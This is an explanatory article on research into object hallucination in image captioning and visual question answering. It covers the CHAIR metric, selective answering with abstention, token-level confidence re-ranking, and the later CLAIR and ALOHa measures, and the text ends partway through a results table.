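# Anna Rohrbach's later work on detecting and measuring hallucinations in image captions

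## Counting invented objects and letting models abstain, 2018 to 2022

Image captioning models, which write sentences describing pictures, sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture. Researchers call this error object hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a count of these errors that researchers still use, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Anna Rohrbach, a joint first author of that paper, later worked with Suzanne Petryk and others at UC Berkeley on the follow-on problem of how a model can signal that it is probably wrong.

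The errors matter most to people who cannot see the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues cited earlier research on automatic captions in which some visually impaired people wanted captions that cover more of the scene and others wanted correct ones. Invented objects are an obvious concern for the second group. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) added that visually impaired users probably cannot check a model's answers.

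Newer systems still have this problem. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks. Its first descriptions of photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but it answered 22.2% of follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Some of the errors were hard to notice, such as confusing 100 mg and 200 mg doses. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

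### Rohrbach's posts and the papers

Rohrbach finished her PhD at Saarland University in 2017. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Anna Rohrbach* page, she joined UC Berkeley that October as a postdoctoral researcher with Trevor Darrell. She then became a research scientist at Berkeley. Hütig (2023), in *Research for trustworthy AI*, announced her move to the Technical University of Darmstadt from 1 September 2023 as professor of "Multimodal Grounded Learning", a post funded partly by the German state of Hesse.

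In her profile for hessian.AI, Hesse's AI research centre, Professor Anna Rohrbach says she is interested in explainable models, diagnosing and correcting bias, and models that can learn from advice given in language. She and Marcus Rohrbach lead the Multimodal AI Lab at TU Darmstadt. The lab's stated aim on the university's website is to develop models that are "human-centric, effective, trustworthy, and reliable".

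Rohrbach co-wrote the two main successors to the work of 2018 and 2022. In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely each word of a caption is to be right. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) built a detector for larger models. Berkeley colleagues wrote two further papers without Rohrbach. In *CLAIR*, Chan, Petryk and colleagues (2023) had a language model grade captions, and in *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) measured hallucination without a fixed list of objects.

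| Work | Year | Authors | Anna Rohrbach an author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, Rohrbach and colleagues | 2018 | A. Rohrbach, Hendricks, Burns, Darrell, Saenko | Yes |
| Reliable VQA, Whitehead and colleagues | 2022 | Whitehead, Petryk, Shakib, Gonzalez, Darrell, A. Rohrbach, M. Rohrbach | Yes |
| Token-level confidence, Petryk and colleagues | 2023 | Petryk, Whitehead, Gonzalez, Darrell, A. Rohrbach, M. Rohrbach | Yes |
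| CLAIR, Chan and colleagues | 2023 | Chan, Petryk, Gonzalez, Darrell, Canny | No |
| ALOHa, Petryk and colleagues | 2024 | Petryk, Chan, Kachinthaya, Zou, Canny, Gonzalez, Darrell | No |
| HaloProbe, Zohrabi and colleagues | 2026 | Zohrabi, Hasani, Gupta, Soleymani Baghshah, A. Rohrbach, M. Rohrbach | Yes |

### How a model writes a caption, and how researchers grade it

A captioning model is a kind of vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text or a score. It writes a caption one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image and what it has written so far. The probability of the token it writes is that token's softmax score.

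Choosing the most likely token at every step does not always produce the most likely sentence, so most captioning systems use beam search, which keeps several candidate captions (five, in most of the 2018 experiments) and ranks them by the sum of their tokens' log probabilities. A high rank means that the model assigns the caption a high probability. Petryk and colleagues noted that a fluent, detailed caption with one invented word can outrank a plainer one that is correct.

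Researchers grade a caption by comparing it with reference captions, which are human-written descriptions of the same image. These usually come from MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. The standard score, CIDEr, measures how much a caption's words and short phrases overlap with the references. A caption can match enough words to score well and still mention an object that is not in the image.

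### CHAIR

CHAIR leaves overall wording aside and looks only at objects. It comes in two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

To find the objects a caption mentions, a program splits it into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms for the 80 MS COCO objects, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. The program then identifies what is in the picture from the MS COCO object labels and from the reference captions, which it searches with the same synonym list. Any object in the caption that appears in neither source counts as hallucinated.

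Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both the object labels and the reference captions. The labels cover dining tables, for instance, but people also write "table" for a coffee table, which has no label. The reference captions miss objects that the labels include, because people leave out much of what they see. With only one source, the program marked real objects as invented, which raised the measured hallucination rate.

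The paper's opening example shows why a separate count was necessary. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, with no bench in sight, the model Neural Baby Talk generated the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". One of the three objects mentioned (the woman, who counts as a person, the phone and the bench) is invented, so CHAIRi is 0.33. CHAIRs is 1.00, since the only caption under test contains an error. A rival model, TopDown, described only a woman talking on a cell phone, and its caption scores zero on both metrics. Yet the caption with the bench scored higher on CIDEr, 0.87 to 0.54.

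On the standard MS COCO test split, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. Neural Baby Talk had the lowest rate, helped by an object detector trained on MS COCO's labels. Rates mostly rose when the test images combined objects in ways that the training captions had not. TopDown's rate, for example, rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

Rohrbach and colleagues also compared five captioning models under two training methods. The standard method teaches a model to predict the next word of a reference caption, while self-critical training directly rewards it for a higher CIDEr score.

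| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | CIDEr, self-critical | CHAIRs, ordinary training | CHAIRs, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, but hallucination rose only for the three that use attention, a mechanism for focusing on parts of the image. The team hypothesized that CIDEr does not penalize invented objects enough, so a model can score higher while hallucinating more. The results for another model, trained to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones, are consistent with this. Its CIDEr score was 79.3, compared with 100.4 for its ordinary version, but the share of its captions with an invented object was also lower, at 8.2%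 compared with 10.7%.

To test whether CHAIR tracks anything people care about, the team asked crowd workers to rate captions from five models for 500 images. CIDEr alone correlated with the ratings at 0.282, and CIDEr combined with CHAIRi at 0.322. The gain is modest, but it means CHAIR carried information that CIDEr lacked.

### Why models invent objects

A captioning model might name an object that isn't in the image because it misreads the image or because it relies on which words usually go together. To tell these causes apart, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one auxiliary model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They then checked which model's predictions were closer to each mistake. For a caption that wrongly ended "with broccoli and a fork", the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table,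 while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

The team also removed parts of TopDown one at a time. Their full version hallucinated in 10.8% of captions. The rate rose to 14.2% without attention, and to 25.7% when they also removed the feature maps that record where things are in the image. So most of the benefit usually credited to attention came from access to spatial detail. As hallucination rose across the versions, their mistakes became less like the image model's guesses and more like the language model's. This pattern supports the language-habit explanation, but it comes from a handful of variants of one architecture and doesn't settle how much of the error that explanation covers.

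Other details support the same conclusion. Invented objects tended to appear late in the sentence, at the sixth word of nine on average, when the model has more preceding text to rely on. Nearly all the models invented a dining table more often than any other object, often after the word "sitting" or "top". One error could also lead to others. When the team blocked TopDown from naming absent objects, the words after the hallucinated one differed from those in the original caption 47.3% of the time.

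### Abstaining instead of answering wrongly

CHAIR requires labels and reference captions for every picture. These are not available when someone points a phone at a medicine bottle, so a model in use has to estimate whether its own output is wrong. Whitehead and colleagues studied this problem in visual question answering (VQA), where a model receives a picture and a question and returns a short answer. VQA models of the time answered every question, so the team gave them the option to abstain.

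Their set-up has two parts. The VQA model *f* produces an answer. A selection function *g* computes a confidence between 0 and 1 and releases the answer only if the confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the average error on those questions alone. If a system answers 200 questions out of 1,000 and gets two of them wrong, its coverage is 20% and its risk 1%. A lower threshold buys more coverage, generally at the price of more risk. (The error can be fractional, because VQA scoring gives partial credit to an answer that only a few of the ten human annotators gave.)

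The simplest measure of confidence is the softmax score of the chosen answer. Using this score, the best model in the study, CLIP-ViL, could answer only 6.8% of the questions at 1% risk, even though it was right about 70% of the time. Calibration, which rescales the scores to better match the real chance of being right, raised coverage to 12.4%. The team's learned selector raised it to 15.6%. The selector is a small network that predicts an answer's accuracy from CLIP-ViL's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined, and the answer.

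Calibration thus accounted for more than half of the improvement. The choice of method hardly mattered at looser tolerances; at 20% risk, coverage was 82.3% with plain softmax scores and 82.7% with the selector. To test whether the selector did better only because it learned from extra data, the team gave the same data to the VQA model instead. Accuracy rose, but coverage at low risk stayed below the selector's. A selector that saw only the question or only the image reached coverage of 0.02% or less at 1% risk.

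A perfect selection function, one that withholds exactly the wrong answers, would have reached 65.7% coverage at 1% risk. Most of CLIP-ViL's correct answers could not be reliably distinguished from its wrong ones.

Risk and coverage are two numbers, which makes models awkward to rank. Whitehead and colleagues therefore proposed a single score, Effective Reliability, written Φc, where *c* is the price of an error. For each question:

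- an answer that is at least partly right earns its accuracy, up to 1;
- an answer that is entirely wrong costs *c*;
- an abstention earns 0.

Φc is the average score over all questions. A model that never answers scores zero, so a negative score means the model would have done better by not answering at all, given the penalty for a wrong answer. With perfect abstention, the score equals ordinary accuracy, about 70% for CLIP-ViL. When CLIP-ViL answered every question, it scored 47.7% with a penalty of 1 and −2,163% with a penalty of 100. With the selector, it scored 55.5% and 8.0%. The right penalty depends on the use, and the paper leaves the choice to whoever deploys the system.

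### The abstention measures in 2026

Researchers still use these measures, although the models of 2022 and their scores are long out of date. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) computed Effective Reliability, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, for small open models on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The five models they report in detail all scored below zero when they simply answered, from −6.6% to −45.7%. Their method strengthens the influence of the image while preserving the effect of an instruction to abstain. It improved all five scores and raised two of them just above zero.

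The learned selector of 2022 needs access to a model's internals, which companies do not expose for their commercial systems. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Marcus Rohrbach, 2026) avoids this problem by having the answering model zoom in on the parts of the image it relies on. Its selector then judges whether those crops show the right place and support the answer. With OpenAI's o3 answering and a penalty of 2 per error, mean Effective Reliability over five benchmarks was 12.2%, compared with 6.6% for a selector trained only on whether answers were correct.

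Strict error limits are still hard to meet without withholding most answers. On HR-Bench-8k, a test with very high-resolution images, Google's Gemini-3-Pro answered 90.1% of the questions correctly, but the SIEVES selector could release only 14.4% of its answers when at most 1% of those released could be wrong. This coverage figure can't be compared directly with the one from 2022 because the benchmarks differ. But it is clearly still hard to tell which of a model's answers are correct, even with models newer than those in which the problem was first found.

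Others have extended the framework beyond questions about still images. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) applies it to video, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) applies it to captions as well as class labels. A single yes-or-no decision suits captions poorly, because abstaining discards the whole sentence even if only one word is doubtful.

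## Token-level confidence as a test of captions, 2023

A system has to find a doubtful word before it can act on it, but many vision-language models of the early 2020s could only score a caption as a whole. Their image-text matching (ITM) score was a single number for how well a sentence fits a picture, and it can be high even when a detail is wrong. Petryk and colleagues gave the example of the caption "A red bird is next to a blue berry" for a picture of a blue bird next to a red berry. The caption names the right objects and colors but pairs them wrongly.

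The team conjectured that this weakness comes from the way models learn to match. A matching model gets one training signal per sentence and needs a great many examples to learn which details matter. A captioning model gets a signal at every token, so its token probabilities might reveal small errors that a sentence score misses. The team called this approach token-level confidence (TLC). They posted the paper in May 2023 and published it at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2024. It later became a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Reliable Multimodal Models*, where Petryk (2024) called Anna and Marcus Rohrbach "de facto third and fourth advisors".

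### Scoring a caption token by token

A captioning model normally writes its own text, but it can also score a caption that someone else supplies. The team gives the model the image and the caption and records the softmax score of each token in turn. For token *k* of a caption *t* and an image *x*, the confidence is

c(k) = p(t(k) | t(1), …, t(k−1), x)

where the vertical bar means "given". This version of the method is TLC-A, where the A stands for "algebraic". It needs no training beyond ordinary captioning.

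To score a word or a whole sentence, the team takes either the average or the minimum of its token confidences. The choice can matter a lot. In an invented example, the tokens of "a dog on a skateboard" score 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.30. The average is 0.80, which looks fairly safe, but the minimum is 0.30, which identifies "skateboard" as the doubtful word.

Raw softmax scores worked surprisingly well for captions, although the 2022 study of visual question answering had found them a weak guide to which answers were right. Petryk and colleagues compared softmax with three other formulas based on the same model outputs, and softmax was narrowly the best at separating correct objects from invented ones.

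### Learning which tokens are right

The team also trained a separate confidence estimator, TLC-L (L for "learned"), similar to the selector from the 2022 study. That selector had learned from graded answers, but individual words in a model's captions had no such grades, so the team made substitute labels from the reference captions.

One of their images shows a dog beside a teddy bear, and one of its reference captions is "a dog sleeping next to a big teddy bear". The program cuts this caption after "a dog" and has the captioning model predict the next token. The model predicts "standing". Other references that begin with "a dog" continue with "asleep" or "laying", so the program accepts "sleeping", "asleep" and "laying" and labels "standing" incorrect.

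The label is only a rough measure of whether a token is correct. If the model had predicted "resting", the program would have marked that wrong too, although it could be a good description of the picture. The program ignores a fifth reference, which has the dog "nestled" beside the bear, because it begins "a white furry puppy dog". The estimator therefore learns to predict whether a token agrees with the wording of a few annotators.

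The estimator is a small, four-layer Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It receives the captioning model's internal representations of the image and the caption, including the words after the token it is assessing. The captioning model doesn't have these later words when it chooses a token, and the team found that using them improved the estimator's results. The team trained the estimator on 16,202 images that had not been used to train the captioning model.

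### Choosing a safer caption

Beam search already produces several candidate captions, so a system can use token confidence to choose among them. The team's procedure starts with the caption the captioning model ranks highest and checks the confidence for every MS COCO object it mentions. If the confidence for any object is below a threshold, the procedure rejects the caption and moves to the next. It outputs the first caption that passes.

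Here is an invented example with a threshold of 0.90:

| Rank | Candidate caption | Object confidences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dog on a couch next to a cat | dog 0.98, couch 0.97, cat 0.55 | Rejected |
| 2 | A dog on a couch with a remote | dog 0.98, couch 0.96, remote 0.82 | Rejected |
| 3 | A dog lying on a couch | dog 0.98, couch 0.97 | Output |

If the third caption had also failed and there were no others, the system would have gone back to the first one, which mentioned the cat. Petryk and colleagues pointed out that it could abstain instead, but they kept the original caption to make the methods easier to compare.

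The team set the real threshold on a separate set of validation images, where about 98.3% of the objects the captioning model named were already correct. They chose it so that at least 99% of the objects above it would be correct, while keeping as many correct objects as possible.

A caption that mentions none of the 80 MS COCO objects passes automatically, which favors vaguer wording. In the paper's examples, "car" became "vehicle" and "apples" became "fruit". The team saw this as reasonable caution because the pictures did not show enough to justify the more specific word.

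### Tests on word order and verbs

All the experiments used OFA, an open vision-language model, in three of its sizes: Tiny (33 million parameters), Base (180 million) and Large (930 million). The ITM scores came from OFA as its developers released it, and the TLC scores came from a version the team trained further on MS COCO captions.

The first test was Winoground, which Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built to find out whether models understand how words combine. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption describes a mug surrounded by grass and the second describes grass inside a mug. The test has three scores:

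- the text score is the share of examples in which the model picks the right caption for both images;
- the image score is the share in which it picks the right image for both captions;
- the group score is the share in which it does both.

Random guessing gets 25% on the text and image scores, because each requires two correct binary choices. The group score requires both correct pairings to score higher than both incorrect ones. There are six equally likely ways to pick the top two of four pairings, so chance is one in six.

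For this test the team averaged the softmax scores over the whole caption. These are the results for OFA-Large, the biggest of the three models:

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| OFA-Large, ITM | 30.75 | 10.25 | 7.25 |
| OFA-Large, TLC-A | 29.25 | 27.00 | 17.50 |

The image and group scores more than doubled, but only to levels indistinguishable from chance. The image score of 27.00 means 108 of 400 examples were correct, while guessing would average 100 with a standard error of about 9. The group score means 70 were correct, while guessing would average 67 with a standard error of about 7. The May 2023 preprint included the claim that both scores were the best yet on Winoground. The conference version dropped that claim and compared the scores with ITM instead.

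ITM could do worse than guessing because a model that prefers the same image for both captions always fails the image score, and a random guesser picks the same image for both only half the time. TLC-A therefore removed some systematic error, but it did not show that OFA understood word order.

Work from the following month offers a likely explanation for the small drop in the text score. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an almost identical score, the geometric mean of a caption's token probabilities, on the model BLIP. They found the same pattern on Winoground, where their score did better than BLIP's own matching score at picking images (21.5 vs. 15.8) but worse at picking captions (27.5 vs. 35.5).

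A caption's probability depends partly on how common its wording is, whatever the picture shows. If one of two captions is much more common, the model gives it a higher probability for both images and fails the text score. When the model compares two images for the same caption, the wording is fixed, so this bias matters much less. Rohrbach's 2018 paper had connected the same reliance on language habits with invented objects in captions.

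Lin and colleagues corrected for it by dividing the probability of the caption given the image by its probability without a real image:

score = P(caption | image) ÷ P(caption)^α

The team estimated the denominator by showing the model pictures of random noise. The exponent α sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). With full correction, BLIP's text score rose from 27.5 to 33.7. TLC-A has no such correction, so it is better suited to comparing images for one caption than captions for one image. Re-ranking compares captions for one image, though the team looked only at the confidence of object words for this task.

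Winoground is also an imperfect test of word order. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, found that only 171 of the 400 examples test it directly. Others depend on factors such as blurry details, odd phrasing or outside knowledge. Newer models do far better. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, reported a group score of 69.75 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When they used the model's scores to choose the better overall pairing of images and captions, its score rose to 91.38, above the crowd workers' 85.50. Guessing gets 50% under that rule.

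The evidence from verbs is stronger. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduced SVO-Probes, a dataset that pairs each sentence with one image that fits it and another that mismatches one element, such as the verb. For "A girl sits on the shore", the wrong image might show a girl walking there. Petryk and colleagues used about 6,500 of the examples in which the verb differs. They used a program to find the verb in each sentence and counted the model as correct if its confidence in that verb was higher for the right image.

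| Model | ITM | TLC-A on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| OFA-Large | 81.23% | 89.47% |
| OFA-Base | 78.44% | 89.64% |
| OFA-Tiny | 65.25% | 81.34% |

Chance is 50%, and with this many examples the gains are far too large to be sampling noise. The smallest model with TLC-A did as well as the largest with ITM, which has 28 times as many parameters. TLC-A had some help, since it was given the word to check while ITM had to judge the whole sentence. The sentence also stayed the same while the image changed, and in such comparisons common wording has little effect on the result.

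These results fit the team's conjecture about sentence-level scores but don't separate it from other differences between the methods. The model learned to produce ITM and TLC-A scores in different ways, and only the TLC version of OFA had the extra training on MS COCO captions. On Winoground, TLC-A is also reduced to one number for the whole sentence. A cleaner test would have compared a sentence average with a single-word score from the same captioning model on the same examples.

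### Tests on invented objects

The team ran two separate tests of whether re-ranking reduces object hallucination. The main one used their own split of MS COCO, with 20,252 test images and 25 candidate captions for each. They also changed the CHAIR program slightly so that it counted only nouns. The results for OFA-Large were:

| Method | Captioning model trained on extra data? | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | CIDEr |
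|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original top caption | No | 2.79% | 1.78% | 144.4 |
| Re-ranking by ITM | No | 2.57% | 1.76% | 126.5 |
| Re-ranking by TLC-A | No | 1.81% | 1.24% | 140.7 |
| Re-ranking by TLC-L | No | 1.74% | 1.17% | 141.8 |
| Original top caption | Yes | 2.20% | 1.38% | 153.3 |
| Re-ranking by TLC-A | Yes | 1.49% | 1.00% | 149.8 |

TLC-L cut the share of captions with an invented object by more than a third and lowered CIDEr by 2.6 points. TLC-A, which doesn't use the learned estimator, achieved most of that reduction, leaving only about 14 more captions with an invented object than TLC-L out of 20,252. Re-ranking by ITM helped much less and lowered CIDEr by almost 18 points.

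In the last two rows of the table, Petryk and colleagues tested whether TLC-L did well only because it had extra data. They trained the captioning model on the images they had reserved for the estimator. This reduced CHAIRs to 2.20%, still above TLC-L's 1.74%, but raised CIDEr to 153.3. They concluded in the preprint that reserving data for a confidence estimator can reduce hallucination more than training the captioning model on it.

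The conference version added the final row, which combines the extra training with plain TLC-A. This system had the lowest hallucination rate and still scored higher on CIDEr than the original model. Anyone who can retrain the captioning model would therefore do better to use the data for that and then re-rank captions by the model's own softmax scores. TLC-L was the better choice when the captioning model could not be changed.

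According to the preprint's appendix, TLC-L's choice fixed 252 of the 566 original captions that had an invented object. It introduced an invented object into 38 of the 19,686 captions that had none, leaving 352 captions with an invented object. In one of the 38, a giraffe "eating something from a persons hand" became a giraffe eating a carrot that wasn't there.

TLC-L chose a different caption for 5,401 images, about 27% of the total. On those images, CHAIRs fell from 6.78% to 2.81%. Roughly 5,000 of the replaced captions therefore had no error that CHAIR could detect, and the number of faulty captions fell by about one for every 25 replaced. The small drop in CIDEr suggests that most of the unnecessary changes did little harm. The selected captions also used a slightly wider vocabulary. In one example, a caption that placed a bird on a nonexistent "metal chair" was replaced by one that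 correctly placed it on a "wrought iron fence".

TLC-L also reduced hallucination when the team produced the 25 candidates by random sampling from the more likely tokens instead of by beam search, lowering CHAIRs from 3.00% to 2.03%. Re-ranking helped the smallest model too, although 8.79% of its captions still contained an invented object, down from 11.01%. With that model, ITM reduced hallucination slightly more than TLC-A did, but it lowered CIDEr much more.

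The 30% reduction in the paper's abstract comes from the second test. To compare their method with earlier work, the team retrained their models for the Karpathy split, the standard division of MS COCO, which has 5,000 test images. They used five candidate captions per image and the original CHAIR program. TLC-L reduced CHAIRi from 2.0% to 1.4% and CHAIRs from 3.1% to 2.0%, while CIDEr fell from 140.7 to 138.4.

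These were the lowest rates yet reported on the benchmark, but much of the improvement came from OFA. The best earlier system, COS-Net, had a CHAIRi of 3.2%. Switching to OFA lowered it by 1.2 points, and TLC-L lowered it by another 0.6. OFA also had the same hallucination rates with and without self-critical training, the CIDEr-based method that had increased object hallucination in several of the 2018 models.

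### Limits of the method

Petryk and colleagues did not calibrate the softmax scores, so a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the word is right. This matters little for comparing two images, but for re-ranking, someone has to set the threshold using labeled images similar to those the system will process. TLC-A therefore needs some labeled data for re-ranking, though much less than TLC-L, which has to learn its estimator from reference captions for such images.

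The learned estimator, TLC-L, was more useful at very strict settings. When the team required 99.5% of accepted objects to be correct, TLC-L could still accept about 60% of the correct ones, while no threshold on the softmax scores or the other formulas could meet the requirement without rejecting every object. Both kinds of score depend on the underlying captioning model. In later work without Rohrbach, Petryk found that softmax scores were no better than chance at identifying the correct words in long captions from newer LLaVA models.

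Gaps in the MS COCO annotations affect both the training and the testing of TLC-L. Annotators sometimes leave out a table that is plainly in the picture. TLC-L rejected some captions that mentioned such tables, and CHAIR counted the rejections as improvements because it relies on the same annotations.

The re-ranking experiments also used confidence only for words naming the 80 MS COCO objects, and CHAIR counted only errors in those words. A caption with the wrong color, the wrong number of people or an invented object outside the list could pass the threshold and count as correct.

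## Measuring hallucination without a fixed object list, from late 2023

Petryk, David Chan and other Berkeley colleagues, working without Rohrbach, developed two measures that do not depend on CHAIR's fixed list of objects. They posted the first, CLAIR, in October 2023 and presented the second, ALOHa, at the language-technology conference NAACL in June 2024.

### Where CHAIR miscounts

CHAIR matches words against a list regardless of their meaning in the sentence, so it can flag correct captions and miss hallucinations. Petryk and colleagues showed a caption that mentioned a nun and some bread that weren't in the picture. CHAIR did not flag either because neither is on the list. The list also treats "mother" and "father" as synonyms for "person". When another caption mentioned a father in a picture of only children, CHAIR did not flag the error because children also count as "person".

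CHAIR can raise false alarms by mistaking other words for objects, such as counting the color "orange" as the fruit. It also doesn't account for hedging. When a caption mentioned a "chair or table", CHAIR marked the table as hallucinated, although the caption offered it only as a possibility.

These miscounts matter more with newer models. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, ran CHAIR on long captions of 500 MS COCO images. For the older open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, only 9 of the 431 hallucinations that CHAIR counted were word-matching errors of the kinds they checked for. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 127 of 440 were. Eighty of those were "orange" as a color, and 44 were mostly verb forms such as "seated", which the program reduces to "seat" and counts as a chair. Qwen's captions also average 318 words, compared with 92 for LLaVA's.

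Wang and Lai then had Claude Opus 5.5 check the other 313 items against the images twice. It found the object absent both times in only 58 cases. In 114 cases the word meant something else. For example, CHAIR had counted "vessel", used for a type of sink, as a boat. Most of the rest were objects that the annotators had missed, borderline cases or items on which the two passes disagreed. By CHAIR's count, 57.8% of Qwen's captions contained an invented object, but the errors confirmed in both passes affected only 54 of the 500 images, or 10.8%. The lower figure isn't the true rate either, because it depends on a model's judgment and leaves out objects that aren't on the list.

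As a model's captions improve, CHAIR's own mistakes make up a larger share of the hallucinations it counts. With Wang and Lai's strictest hallucination filter, CHAIR still counted 137 invented objects in Qwen's captions, but 123 of these were word-matching errors.

A fixed list can also hide the side effects of a correction. In a separate test on 500 images from AMBER, a benchmark with its own object list, the filter removed every listed object that the judges had found to be invented. But the model replaced some of the blocked words with unlisted ones, and the number of invented objects that weren't on the list rose from 153 to 210.

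Some researchers correct for these errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, left "orange" out of their main analysis because CHAIR consistently misread it. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no single measure has become standard, and researchers usually report CHAIR alongside tests in which they ask a model whether a given object is in the image.

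### CLAIR: one grade for the whole caption

CLAIR prompts a language model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the caption under test and the reference captions describe the same image. The model has no access to the image itself. It returns a score and a short reason. Chan and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and PaLM, and also averaged the three scores.

They measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two scores rank all items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of captions rated by experts, the averaged score had a tau of 0.627, compared with 0.439 for CIDEr and 0.736 between human raters. The team also reused the human ratings of five captioning models from the 2018 CHAIR paper. The averaged score ranked the five models exactly as people did. CIDEr had a tau of 0.4, which means it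 ordered about seven of the ten possible pairs correctly.

CLAIR agreed well with human judgments of overall caption quality, but it wasn't especially sensitive to invented objects. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) compared results on FOIL, a dataset of MS COCO captions in which one object is replaced by a similar but wrong one, such as a bus by a car. CLAIR scored the original caption higher in 81.4% of cases, compared with 85.7% for CIDEr.

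A single score also can't show whether a caption contains a wrong word, or which word it is. One caption in the CLAIR paper read "A boy jumps into the blue pool water." The explanation generated with its score was partly that the caption lacked detail about the boy's appearance and didn't mention a pier. A low score can therefore result from omissions as well as errors. The explanation may identify an error, but Chan and colleagues warned that the language model can hallucinate in its explanations too, and that they had no direct way to trace a change in score to a change in the caption.

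### How ALOHa works

ALOHa (Assessment with Language models for Object Hallucination) gives each object its own score, so it can point to the likely error. It also uses a language model, but only to find the objects:

1. GPT-3.5 lists the visible objects in the caption, along with any adjectives, and does the same for the reference captions. The prompt tells it to leave out things with no visible form, such as sounds and emotions.
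2. The program removes objects that the caption only calls possible. For "a fork or a knife", it tries each option and keeps the one that fits better.
3. The program expands the reference list. It adds objects that an image detector finds in the picture, and it adds the bare noun for every described object, so "white shirt" also yields "shirt". A caption that just mentions a shirt then gets full credit, while "purple shirt" does not.
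4. A text-embedding model turns each object's name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares every caption object with every reference object and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1.
5. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, pairs caption objects with reference objects one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

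Each object's score is the similarity of its pair, and the caption's score is the lowest of these:

ALOHa(caption) = min over objects *c* of similarity(*c*, its matched reference object)

As in token-level confidence, the minimum keeps correct words from masking a wrong one.

Suppose a caption reads "A cow and a horse next to a bike, possibly near a barn", and the references yield a cow, a bicycle and a fence. The program drops the barn because the caption only calls it possible. With invented similarities, the comparison might look like this:

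| Caption object | Cow | Bicycle | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | **1.00** | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Horse | 0.60 | 0.25 | **0.30** |
| Bike | 0.15 | **0.90** | 0.20 |

The horse is most similar to the reference cow, but the caption's cow is a closer match. The pairs in bold have a total similarity of 2.20, more than any other one-to-one pairing. That pairing matches the horse with the fence, so the caption scores 0.30 and the horse is the suspected hallucination. CHAIR would only mark each object as hallucinated or not. ALOHa's scores are graded, so mistaking a dog for a wolf lowers the score less than mistaking it for a potato.

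Each step can go wrong. In the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 listed a sun as an object because the caption said "sunny day", and the sun scored only 0.36. "Cloudy sky" was correct but scored 0.45 because no reference mentioned it. GPT-3.5 also listed a "dining table" that was missing from one set of references, which gave a wrongly described table in the caption a high score of 0.74. Such made-up objects were about 3% of those it listed.

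### Tests against CHAIR

Petryk and colleagues built a benchmark called HAT (Hallucination Test) from MS COCO images and captions generated by four systems. Crowd workers' labels weren't reliable enough, so trained experts marked every word that the image did not support. The test portion has 400 captions.

One of the team's two measures was average precision (AP), which shows how well a metric separates faulty captions from correct ones. The metric ranks the captions from most to least suspicious. At each cutoff in the ranking, precision is the share of captions above it that contain an error. AP averages these precisions, giving more weight to cutoffs that add more of the faulty captions. CHAIR gives only a yes or no for each caption, which doesn't produce a full ranking, so its AP is only roughly comparable.

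Localization accuracy (LA) is the share of captions containing a hallucination in which the metric correctly identifies a hallucinated object. ALOHa is counted as correct only if the object it scores lowest is hallucinated, while CHAIR is counted as correct if any object it flags is hallucinated.

The team also compared ALOHa with RefCLIPScore, which uses the image-text model CLIP to compare a caption with both the image and the references. RefCLIPScore gives only one score per caption, so LA can't be calculated for it.

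| Test set | Measure | CHAIR | RefCLIPScore | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
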